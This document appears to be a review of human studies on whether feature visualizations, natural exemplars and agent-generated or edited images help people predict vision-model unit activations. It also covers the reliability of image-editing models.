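The comparison may favor natural references because they look more like the natural queries. In the laboratory studies, the strongly activating natural references and queries all came from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most. If most of these show spaniels, a participant can match a spaniel to other spaniels without knowing whether the unit responds to ears, fur or something else. A feature visualization of curly brown texture might describe the unit more accurately but be harder to match to a photograph.

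Borowski and colleagues reply that natural queries are the right test because people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization see an advantage in images that don't have to look natural, because such images can supposedly show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If that were true, the images should have helped people predict the unit's responses.

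The reply works if the goal is to predict how a unit will respond to photographs, because people should then look at photographs. But it doesn't establish that people who saw natural exemplars understood the unit better, since they could also have answered correctly by matching spaniels to spaniels. To distinguish understanding from matching, the test needs query images that show the same thing overall but differ in the feature the unit responds to.

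The feature visualizations also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did, so they showed what a unit responds to far outside its usual range. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of the natural exemplars. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable features. Images made with this method seem to be interpretable only when they activate the unit more strongly than natural images do.

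### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered

The second study in the series tested Olah and colleagues' argument that feature visualizations distinguish what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. For example, a visualization that contains only a dog's eyes supposedly shows that the unit responds to the eyes and not to the whole face. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who know the cause should be able to predict how an intervention, such as covering the eyes, changes the unit's response.

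The example in their instructions to participants paired a unit whose visualizations contain bird-like shapes with a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water. Participants saw two copies of the photograph, one with a square patch over the bird and one with a patch over the dog, and had to say which copy activated the unit more. The right answer is the copy with the dog covered, because the bird is still visible.

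Most real trials were harder. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and tried a patch in every possible position. The patch was 90 pixels wide, 40% of the photograph's width, and had the average color of the pixels it covered. Participants chose between the position that left the activation lowest and the one that left it highest.

Overall resemblance to the reference images no longer helps much, because both queries are copies of the same photograph and so show the same spaniel, for example. This design therefore addresses most of the objection to the first study.

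The researchers tested 18 units with five groups of 50 online participants. One group saw nine feature visualizations and another saw nine natural exemplars. A third saw five natural exemplars and four visualizations, a combination researchers often use. A fourth saw natural exemplars with everything blurred except the most important region, and the last saw no reference images.

Accuracy was about 67% with feature visualizations, between 66% and 67% with each of the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no references. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. By the formula above, reference images of any kind raised the share of trials in which people knew the answer from about 20% to 34%.

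People could beat chance without reference images because some patches obviously hide more than others. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several simple rules that use no information about the unit. One was to choose the copy whose patch hides less of the main object, and another was to choose the copy whose patch covers a plainer area, such as sky. Both scored 63%, only four points below people who had studied nine feature visualizations.

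Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. The patches might also have made the photographs unlike the network's training images, but the network's top five guesses for the covered and original photographs overlapped in 97.8% of cases. This check is fairly lenient because the guesses can overlap even when a particular unit behaves unusually.

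A better explanation is that the patch was too coarse. A square 40% as wide as the picture will often hide a dog's eyes and most of its face, so knowing that the unit responds only to eyes may not help anyone choose between two patch positions. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limited how precisely it could cover the important part. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two positions differed more in their effect on the unit. A test with smaller patches, or with edits that remove one feature and leave the rest, might still show an advantage for feature visualizations.

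The study therefore doesn't refute the causal argument, but leaves it without support from human predictions. Natural exemplars also lost the advantage they had in the first study. People were poor at predicting the effect of an intervention from either kind of image, which is a good reason to carry out the intervention and report the measured activations.

### More networks and less extreme photographs

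The first two studies used one network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task again, this time to test 767 units in nine models. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks. The models differed in size, design and training data, mainly to test whether larger models, or those trained on more data, had units that were easier to understand. Their units were no easier to understand, and people scored about 80% on all nine models with natural exemplars.

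Natural exemplars beat feature visualizations in all seven models where the researchers compared them. The researchers made no visualizations for the two vision transformers. An existing method for transformers produced recognizable images, but it added so much noise that it was in effect searching at random, and without the noise the images became unintelligible.

One of the seven models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that such training leads to cleaner feature visualizations. People scored significantly higher with this model's visualizations than with those of any other model except GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), but natural exemplars were still far more helpful.

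All three studies made their visualizations with Olah and colleagues' method or an adaptation of it, so the results might reflect the weaknesses of one method. Borowski and colleagues acknowledged this in the first study. By the third, the researchers had found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks, so they wrote a procedure that chose the most important settings separately for each unit. They also argued that their methods were the best and most widely used available. That argument was fair in 2023, but it doesn't apply to methods that came later or work differently.

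*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the occlusion task to compare a newer method, MACO, with Olah and colleagues' method on three networks. The comparison can help researchers choose a visualization method, but it can't help them decide whether to use photographs instead.

Some evidence also goes against natural exemplars. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of random noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. Its human test used photographs that activated a unit strongly but that the network represented quite differently from the unit's top exemplars. Participants chose between two new photographs similar to the one being explained. They scored 58.4% with the exaggerated photographs, 55.9% with natural exemplars and 50.3% with no explanation. The difference between the first two is small, and all three scores are low, but natural exemplars may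 lose their advantage when a photograph activates the unit for an unusual reason.

The choice of query images probably made both methods look better than they are. In the standard version of the 2023 task, the strongly activating queries ranked between about 181st and 200th among the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. Most photographs for which anyone would want to predict a unit's response are much less extreme.

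Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on two models, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP's method. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating queries from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and made the weakly activating queries less extreme too. A photograph at the 99th percentile still ranks among the unit's top 13,000 or so out of 1.28 million, but accuracy with feature visualizations fell close to chance. Accuracy with natural exemplars also fell sharply, and fell further with queries from the 95th and 85th percentiles. They didn't test visualizations at those levels because accuracy was already so low. Units that were easy to predict in the standard task often became hard in the new one.

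This might be an unfair test if a unit did one thing at very high activations and something else at moderate ones, since the references would show the wrong behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues examined the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very high values. They concluded that the easier and harder queries probably involved the same behavior. But a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars could also have a smooth distribution if the images included enough dogs and cars of every kind.

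In either case, people who knew what activated a unit most could tell little about the photographs that activated it slightly less. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes don't determine its other activations, which allows for this result, and here it occurred with ordinary photographs and units.

People's confidence also predicted their accuracy less well with feature visualizations than with natural exemplars. Confident answers were more often correct than unconfident ones for almost all models when people saw natural exemplars, but for two models at most when they saw feature visualizations.

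### Right answers without understanding

In the two-photograph task, a participant can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references include corn and one of the queries shows corn, the other query is probably the right answer. Some participants in the first study said they had used this kind of elimination.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) took trials from the 2023 study and replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

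This makes scores from different models hard to compare. The 2023 study gave ResNet-50 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 scoring 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 above its own. But subtraction penalizes ResNet-50, whose higher baseline leaves less room to improve. As a share of the possible improvement, the scores are nearly equal, at (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt the original ranking, but only weak evidence for the reverse.

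Elimination could also have favored natural exemplars over feature visualizations. A photograph of corn is easy to recognize and rule out, while a synthetic image that activates the unit weakly may be as puzzling as one that activates it strongly. But two of Borowski and colleagues' four arrangements had no weakly activating references, so people couldn't use elimination, and natural exemplars still did better. The gap was 9 percentage points when people saw one strongly activating image, and 19 when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. Elimination might explain part of the larger gap, but so could having more images to learn from.

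A later project makes the worry about visual matching more serious. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automated measure of how interpretable a unit is that correlates well with human results. According to Colin and colleagues, it replaces human judgments with a calculation of how similar pairs of images look. That calculation involves no hypothesis about the unit, so people's scores alone can't show that they formed one, though they may have.

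Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't answer by ruling out a second option. They used these tasks to study six vision transformers, two trained on labelled photographs and four newer "foundation models" trained for general use, and collected about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, they studied features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

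For each feature, participants saw a MACO visualization, nine natural exemplars, and heatmaps showing which parts of the exemplars activated the feature. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 meant the feature was no more active there than on average across the photograph. The median score was 86 for ViT-B, a model trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models. In the other task, participants described the feature in a short sentence. The descriptions fitted the features of foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, and different people's descriptions agreed less often.

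Every participant saw synthetic and natural images together, so these results can't show which kind helped more. The measurement is closer, though, to what an interpretability agent is supposed to produce, a sentence describing what a unit responds to. But the researchers scored each sentence by using CLIP to compare it with the most active regions of the natural exemplars, so a sentence can score well by naming something that merely accompanies the cause, such as a shirt collar for a feature that responds to bow ties.

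Participants' confidence was again misleading. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2 features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six models on the clicking task, and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least.

A more demanding test would ask people to predict activation levels on ordinary photographs as well as extreme ones. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a small study of this kind, with 21 initial participants and two sparse autoencoder features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water. Participants saw five strongly activating photographs with the activation marked on each region, then rated the activation of 16 regions in each of ten new photographs as low, medium or high. Five of the new photographs activated the feature strongly and five were random. Sessions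 took 25 minutes on average for only two features, so a study of hundreds of units would be expensive. But running this test with feature visualizations for half of the participants and natural exemplars for the other half would show whether the natural exemplars' advantage extends to photographs not chosen for their activation.

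## Do those results apply to realistic generated images?

The human studies compared natural exemplars with feature visualizations, which rarely look like photographs. An agent's images usually look like photographs, and they start from a written hypothesis instead of a unit's gradient. Natural exemplars might still explain a unit better than an agent's images, but the human studies can't establish that on their own. The closest evidence comes from studies that made visualizations more natural by constraining them or using an image generator.

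### Natural images tilted toward a unit

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the explanation of a unit as a whole distribution of images, q. Images from q should reach some target activation on average, and q should otherwise stay as close as possible to p, the distribution of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The distribution that reaches the target with the smallest divergence is

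q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the target determines β. When β is 0, q is just the distribution of natural images. As β rises, strongly activating images become more likely, but an image that almost never occurs in nature stays unlikely unless its activation is high enough to compensate.

Zhou and colleagues draw images from q with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, computes how to change it to raise the activation, and nudges the picture in that direction. EnergyDPS uses no prompt. The sampling is approximate because the exact correction at each step is too hard to compute.

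EnergyDPS was tested on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. EnergyDPS was compared with MACO, which constrains a visualization to have some of the statistics of a photograph, and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the input to a text-to-image model until its pictures activate the feature. All three methods were tuned to reach similar activations.

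Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, then rated the images. For each feature and method, they saw a grid of four images without the method's name. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed it.

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score. Zhou and colleagues report human averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. But the four people's separate scores, also listed in the paper, average 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02, so it is unclear whether DiffExplainer or MACO came second. The raters also used the scale very differently. One gave MACO an average of 2.77 and another gave it 1.02.

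The raters' descriptions varied least for EnergyDPS (variance 0.25), slightly more for DiffExplainer (0.26), and most for MACO (0.29). The pilot included no natural exemplars, so it didn't test whether any of the three methods improves on them.

### Clear pictures and correct predictions

Suppose a unit responds to curved edges, and its explanation is four convincing pictures of bicycle wheels. Every rater would probably give the pictures the top clarity score of 4 and write "wheels", which would be the wrong description. Ratings like these measure whether pictures share an obvious subject, not whether people can predict the unit's activation.

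Most human studies of generator-based explanations have collected ratings, and the three described here did not require participants to predict anything about a unit. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi et al., 2024) highlighted parts of real photographs and asked 100 graduate students how strongly an explanation image resembled those parts. Its method averaged 3.08 out of 5, against 2.40 for an older technique that alters an image to raise a unit's activation. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses Stable Diffusion both to visualize units and to edit photographs until a classifier changes its answer. Its raters judged only the edited photographs and called 76% realistic, compared with 40% for an earlier method. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) had 50 people judge whether edited faces and birds showed the intended attribute and whether the edit had affected anything else.

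Ratings can also make images look less useful than they are. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found feature visualizations as explanations of why certain photographs activated a unit. Opinions varied widely and were neutral on average, yet people predicted activations well above chance with the same visualizations.

Researchers have run prediction tests on two newer methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, MACO. MACO uses the Fourier transform to separate an image into magnitudes (how much detail it has at each scale and orientation) and phases (how that detail lines up to form shapes). It fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases. This keeps out the excess fine detail that spoils older visualizations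 of large networks, without an image generator.

Fel and colleagues had 174 people do a version of the 2021 study's covered-photograph task for three networks. They tested two versions of MACO, one of which made unimportant regions transparent. The two versions multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 and 2.5 compared with showing no reference images. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise accuracy from 60% to 75%. Results with Olah and colleagues' reference images did not differ significantly from results without any.

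This is good evidence that a more natural look can help people predict, but the units were unusually easy to explain because they all came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as "Nile crocodile" or "broccoli". Someone who recognizes a crocodile in the visualization only has to pick the copy where the crocodile is still visible. For a unit deeper inside a network, recognizing the subject of the picture may not reveal which part of it matters.

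The other method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), takes patches of real photographs that strongly activate a unit and adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the patches. It does this instead of maximizing the unit's activation. It also weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird, for example, should not end up in the image for a beak unit.

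In a prediction test with 42 people and nine inner units of a ResNet-50, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Olah and colleagues' method. These figures match 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers. The test had no group without reference images, and some of the high scores may come from easy photographs. Fel and colleagues found this problem in a pilot, where people without references got 83% right because one of the two patches often covered only background. They then made their main test harder.

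Both tests suggest that natural-looking visualizations help people more than the older kind did, so the advantage that photographs had in the earlier studies may be smaller now. Neither test included natural exemplars, so the results don't show whether that advantage has disappeared.

### Details that the unit ignores

A generator that has learned what photographs look like makes an explanation easy to read, partly by filling in whatever usually goes with the thing the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues' formula shows why this happens even when the method works perfectly. Suppose the curved-edge unit returns an activation of 8 both for a complete wheel and for a bare arc on a plain background. Because the activations are equal, the exponential terms cancel:

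q(wheel) / q(arc) = p(wheel) / p(arc)

If natural images show far more wheels than bare arcs, the explanation of a unit that responds to arcs will mention wheels. The generated images will then include spokes, tires and a road, none of which affects the unit.

Someone who has seen these pictures will correctly predict that a photograph of a bicycle activates the unit more than a photograph of a flat field. They will probably choose wrongly between a coffee cup with a round rim and a bicycle wheel seen edge-on. A bare arc would have looked odd and might have been hard to interpret, but it would have suggested the cup. Which picture is more useful depends on which photographs people need to make predictions about.

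Zhou and colleagues guided their sampler by both a feature's activation and how well the picture matched a fixed text prompt, as measured by CLIP. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content changed drastically. The feature's nearly constant activation can't explain those changes, which the prompt largely determined. An agent writes its own prompts, so it can easily produce a strongly activating picture whose content mostly reflects the prompt.

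The reference images have a similar influence in VITAL. Görgün and colleagues contaminated the photographs that guide a class visualization by adding images from other classes. With 20 images added, ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the visualizations to the intended class, but CLIP, which they used as a stand-in for how recognizable the visualizations are in general, identified only 47%, down from 67%.

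A generator can also hide what a unit responds to. Pennisi and colleagues visualized the "bee" output of CaffeNet, an older classifier, using an earlier method and DiffExplainer. The earlier method, which searched only the images that one generator could make, produced bees. DiffExplainer produced flowers, which suggests that the classifier partly relied on the flowers in its training photographs. The bee images were easy to read and matched expectations, so someone who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

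Making images less natural also has drawbacks. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping, the added noise and the transparency from MACO, the average class score rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class. But they also point out that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and that a visualization may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a feature the network shouldn't be using. Zhou and colleagues warn that relying on natural images can favor plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that influence the model.

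An agent can overcome this limit of a single visualization by asking for varied images. If a wheel, a coffee cup and a stone archway all activate the unit about equally, a person can see that the spokes don't matter. Four wheels with different backgrounds would be much less informative.

### From feature visualizations to agent-made images

Agent-made images look more realistic than the visualizations in the earlier studies, which weakens the case for applying those studies' results to them. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study found the visualizations exhausting to understand, and a clean picture of a dog avoids that problem. But in the 2021 covered-photograph study, natural exemplars, which are fully realistic, helped people no more than visualizations did. Realism may therefore help people match one picture to another without helping them work out what causes the response.

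Agent-made images could compare better or worse with natural exemplars than the earlier visualizations did. Optimization made those visualizations activate units far more strongly than natural exemplars do, whereas rewording a prompt rarely has such an extreme effect. Agent-made images may therefore be a better guide to a unit's usual behavior. But a visualization is derived from the unit's own gradient, while an agent's image shows whatever the agent guessed. If the guess is wrong, the image will clearly illustrate the wrong concept, and natural exemplars could outperform it by even more than they outperformed the visualizations. Choosing images for their high activations adds a further bias.

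*DiG-IN* combines the two approaches. A vision-language model lists the objects in the photographs that most activate a unit, and Stable Diffusion generates pictures of each object. The method then picks the object whose pictures activate the unit most on average and optimizes the picture further using the unit's gradient. *DiG-IN* distinguished four units that all responded to some kind of water. Each responded strongly to its own type of water and only weakly to the pictures made for the other three. An agent limited to written prompts could generate the initial pictures but couldn't do the gradient optimization.

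Labels are another reason not to apply the earlier results directly. Participants in those studies saw pictures without labels, while an agent's images normally come with a label because the prompt puts the concept into words. A label such as "bow ties" might let people predict the unit's responses well without any pictures, so a good score wouldn't show that the pictures had helped.

Natural exemplars probably keep their advantage over realistic generated images when a unit responds to something that has no name, because such a feature is hard to describe in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given activation, restricting images to those a prompt can produce cannot bring an explanation closer to natural images and may move it further away. They also tried DEXTER, which searches for actual words, on a feature whose images suggest a wing-like pattern. Its best result reached an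 activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. That is only one feature, and an agent that revises its prompts after looking at the results might do better.

Agents may have the most to offer in producing low-activation images. In Borowski and colleagues' study, people did better when they also saw images that activated the unit weakly, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions. Those images were usually unrelated to the strongly activating ones. An agent can instead show the same face with and without a bow tie, along with both activations, which directs attention to the one feature that is supposed to matter. A report that shows only the picture with the tie loses this advantage. *DiG-IN* makes similar pairs from real photographs. For one unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it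 removed the sand. The earlier studies did not test pairs like these, so they are a poor guide to how much the pairs help.

The answer also depends on the prediction task. If people must choose between two photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range, natural exemplars have the same advantage over generated images that they had over visualizations, so the earlier result is likely to hold, at least when people see no labels. If people must predict what happens when someone removes the tie, a pair of edited images gives them almost exactly the information they need, and natural exemplars had no advantage on the closest earlier task. For photographs with only moderately high activations, people did badly with both natural exemplars and visualizations, and realistic images of what activates a unit most strongly may not help much either.

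### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here showed people agent-made images and then measured how well those people predicted a unit's activation on natural images. The evaluation of MAIA came fairly close. Rott Shaham and colleagues had human experts investigate a quarter of the units with the same tools as the agent, including the image generator, and write their own labels. But the researchers scored those labels on newly generated images, and the experts made no predictions about photographs.

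A small experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would pick 60 units at random from a network trained on photographs and run an agent on each. Participants would see only the agent's label for a third of the units, the label and nine natural exemplars for another third, and the label and nine agent-made images, picked by a rule fixed in advance, for the rest. Each unit would appear in all three conditions, but for different people. Keeping the label the same would show what each kind of image adds to it.

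People would do Borowski and colleagues' task, choosing between two photographs that neither the agent nor the exemplar search had used. Half of the pairs could come from the extremes of the unit's activation range, to allow comparison with the earlier studies. In each of the other pairs, both photographs should show the same kind of object, such as a spaniel, but produce clearly different activations, so that people couldn't answer just by matching the subject.

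Sixty participants who each answered one question per unit would provide 1,200 answers per condition. Precision depends more on the number of units than on the number of people, because some units are much easier to explain than others. If the difference in accuracy between two conditions has a standard deviation of 0.3 across units, the average difference over 60 units has a standard error of 0.3/√60, or about 0.04. The experiment would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 percentage points. The gap between natural exemplars and visualizations was about this size in the first study and bigger in the larger online study.

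It would also be cheap. Participants in Fel and colleagues' study answered 57 questions in about seven minutes and earned $1.40 each, so 60 people would cost $84 at the same rate, plus the cost of running the agent.

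## Do generated and edited images show what the agent asked for, and only that?

An agent-made image supports an explanation only if it shows what the agent asked for and nothing else that affects the unit has changed. MAIA's original editing model often met neither condition. Newer models usually make the requested change but still tend to change other things.

### Wrong or missing content

Rott Shaham and colleagues describe common failures of MAIA's image tools. Stable Diffusion had difficulty assigning attributes to the right part of a picture, so a request for a man in a red tie beside a woman in a blue dress might produce a blue tie and a red dress. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with edits specified relative to objects in the picture, and with unusual edits such as replacing a person with a vase. These errors sometimes led MAIA to the wrong conclusion about a unit.

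Failures on unusual requests are especially damaging because many of the most informative tests need unusual pictures, such as a bow tie without a suit.

A better generator helped somewhat. Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and scored MAIA's labels by the difference in a unit's average activation between images that should activate it and images that shouldn't. The difference rose from 2.23 to 3.11 for ResNet-152 and from 1.87 to 2.44 for CLIP, but fell slightly, from 2.21 to 2.15, for the vision transformer DINO.

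Generated images in recent work still sometimes lack the requested content. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) used GPT-4o to check 78,872 images, each generated to depict an answer to a question about a photograph, and found that about 22% did not show the intended answer. Such answers can be harder to draw than an object such as a bow tie, so an agent's failure rate may be lower.

In about 15% of the images, the generator wrote the answer on the picture as text. This could badly mislead an agent, because if a picture of a bow tie also contains the words "bow tie", a unit that responds to lettering will seem to respond to bow ties.

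### Testing absence without removing anything

In MAIA's documentation, Rott Shaham and colleagues instruct the agent to avoid words like "remove" when it requests edits and to ask for replacements instead, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. They added this rule because it prevented some editing failures, but it means that every test of an object's absence also adds something new to the image.

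Suppose a unit's activation is 6.0 for a man in a bow tie, 2.0 for the same man with a bare neck, and 4.5 when he wears a plain shirt. Replacing the tie with the shirt lowers the activation by only 1.5, although removing the tie would lower it by 4.0. An agent might wrongly conclude that the tie hardly matters. Trying several replacements would help. If a shirt, a beard and a necklace all lower the activation, the missing tie is a more likely cause than any one replacement.

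SAIA, the agent that Li and colleagues built, tests the absence of an attribute partly by generating new pictures of the target object without that attribute. The agent then doesn't have to choose something to replace the attribute, but everything else in the picture can change too.

Removing objects has become more practical. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a recent editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove single objects from photographs. Three people each checked 60 of the resulting pairs, and the right object was gone in 93.3% of their judgments.

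However, they saw only edits that had passed automatic filters, which were 35.5% of candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other. The filters rejected photographs in which a vision-language model found no removable object, edits that changed more than 20% of the pixels, and edits in which less than half of the changed area was on the named object. An agent that used every edit without filtering would probably do worse.

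Even a perfect removal adds something to the image, because the editing model has to fill the gap. If it removes a bow tie, it must paint a neck, a collar or some buttons in its place. The agent no longer has to name a replacement, but it also loses control over what fills the gap.

### Why edits spread beyond the named object

A text-guided editing model usually redraws the whole picture. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on photographs edited this way. It writes a caption for a photograph, changes one aspect of the caption, such as a dog's breed, and edits the photograph to match.

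The editing starts by running a diffusion model backwards, which turns the photograph into noise from which the model can recover it. The model then turns the noise back into a picture, guided by the new caption. Without further constraints, changing even one word can alter the whole image, because the caption guides every step.

LANCE limits unintended changes by reusing attention maps from the original image. These maps record how the parts of the picture relate to each other and to the words of the caption. Reusing them for more of the generation steps preserves more of the original but can block the edit. A large edit, such as a new background, requires reusing them for fewer steps, which also allows other things to change.

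InstructPix2Pix follows an instruction instead of a new caption, but it also generates a whole new image. Either way, the model tends to add things that usually accompany the requested change. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the model also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed apparent race. A unit that responded more to the lifeguard picture might therefore be responding to muscles rather than to lifeguards.

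Fifteen people rated 50 of LANCE's edited images. The average score was 3.7 out of 5 for whether the picture showed the requested edit and 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to it. Background edits scored lowest on the first measure, at 3.3, partly because the model sometimes altered the wrong region. These ratings cover only changes that people can see.

### How much editing models change

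*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) has the most direct measurements of MAIA's editing model. Alavi wanted to stop classifiers from relying on irrelevant features, such as the water behind a bird, and compared three ways of editing those features. He tested them on 200 images from each of three datasets. Two contain birds pasted onto land or water scenes, one of these with added watermarks, and the third contains cars in urban or rural settings. Because the images were composites, Alavi could check automatically whether an edit had altered the bird or car, which was supposed to stay the same.

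| Method | Requested change made | Main object altered | Accepted by checker and correct in both respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 29.5–42% | 75–81% | 0.5–8% |
| InstructPix2Pix with the original object pasted back | 30–32% | 0–0.5% | 26.5–29.5% |
| Redrawing only the area around the object | 28.5–50.5% | 0% | 27.5–47% |

On the car images, one of the three datasets, InstructPix2Pix made the requested change 29.5% of the time and left the car intact 19% of the time, but only 0.5% of its edits did both and passed an automatic check. The two success rates alone would not show how rarely an edit was usable. For this reason, *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edited X-ray as valid only if the target changed, nothing else did, and the image quality was acceptable.

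Alavi counted an object as altered if its pixels had changed enough, so some of the altered birds and cars may have looked the same to a person. Another automatic check, which looked for changes in the object's identity or class, flagged 43–56% of them. The subtler changes could still matter to a unit that responds to fine texture.

The automatic check in the table used a vision-language model to judge whether the main object was unchanged and whether the requested edit had happened. Both judgments were unreliable. Depending on the dataset, 38.5% to 81.4% of the InstructPix2Pix edits the model accepted had altered the main object. When Alavi redrew only the backgrounds of the bird images without watermarks, the model classified 92.5% of the edits as having happened, but a separate detector found the intended background in only 53% of the edits the model accepted.

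This is a reason for caution with agents, which also rely on vision-language models to inspect their images. MAIA's description tool may also miss changes outside the regions that activated the unit, because it concentrates on those regions. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to catch generation and editing failures.

Newer studies suggest that editing models now follow instructions better than they preserve everything else. In *EditInspector* (2025), three people judged each edit. They found that 85% of edits reflected the instruction, but rated only 8% as simply accurate and 77% as accurate but unexpected. They found significant visual artifacts in 38% of edits.

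He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, tested 15 current editing setups on much harder requests. The instructions for editing a single image averaged about 79 tokens, whereas an agent might just ask for a bow tie. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest on these edits, at 4.076 out of 5. In one failed edit, a model turned a pair of boots silver but didn't change a ceramic ornament that it should have changed too. The result scored 5 out of 5 for both preservation and visual quality, so a quick look might not reveal the mistake.

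Editing models also still make unrequested changes. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compared pictures before and after editing by Qwen-Image-Edit. The model visibly altered a fox in one picture and a woman's appearance in another, although neither was related to the instruction.

Small changes can build up when an agent edits the same image repeatedly. *ACEdit* (2026) scored pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved unedited content after ten successive edits. The unmodified editing model scored 3.03 and the best method scored 3.85. An agent should therefore start each test from the original image where possible.

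Many measures of unrequested change cover only the area outside the object being edited. For example, *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) averages the pixel differences outside a mask of the target, and *GEditBench v2* (2026) tells its judge to ignore the target area. But *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) notes that an edit meant to change an object's color can also change its shape. If an agent asks for a bow tie to be made red and the edit also enlarges it, neither of the first two measures will detect the change in size.

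*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the mask and little outside it. It also allows for small shifts of the whole picture, which would otherwise make every region appear to have changed. These checks are useful for discarding bad edits, but an edit could still pass with the wrong change inside the mask, such as a necktie when the agent asked for a bow tie.

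### Subtracting the effect of the editing model

A simple control is to make an irrelevant edit with the same tool. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 3.0 to 6.5 when an editing model adds a bow tie to a picture of a man. To check whether the tie caused the whole increase of 3.5, the agent asks the same model to add a wristwatch to the original picture. The wristwatch should not matter to the unit, but the activation still rises to 5.0, an increase of 2.0.

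The watch picture contains no bow tie, yet its activation is 2.0 higher than the original's. If the two edits disturb the picture equally, the tie accounts for only

6.5 − 5.0 = 1.5

of the rise of 3.5. The other 2.0 comes from redrawing the picture, perhaps because the model smoothed the man's skin.

If adding the tie disturbed the picture half as much as adding the watch did, redrawing would explain only 1.0 of the rise and the tie would explain 2.5. If it disturbed the picture more, the tie might explain almost nothing. The irrelevant edit should therefore be similar in size and kind to the edit being tested. Several irrelevant edits are better than one because their results may vary. If ten of them gave activations between 3.5 and 7.0, a result of 6.5 for the bow tie would be unremarkable.

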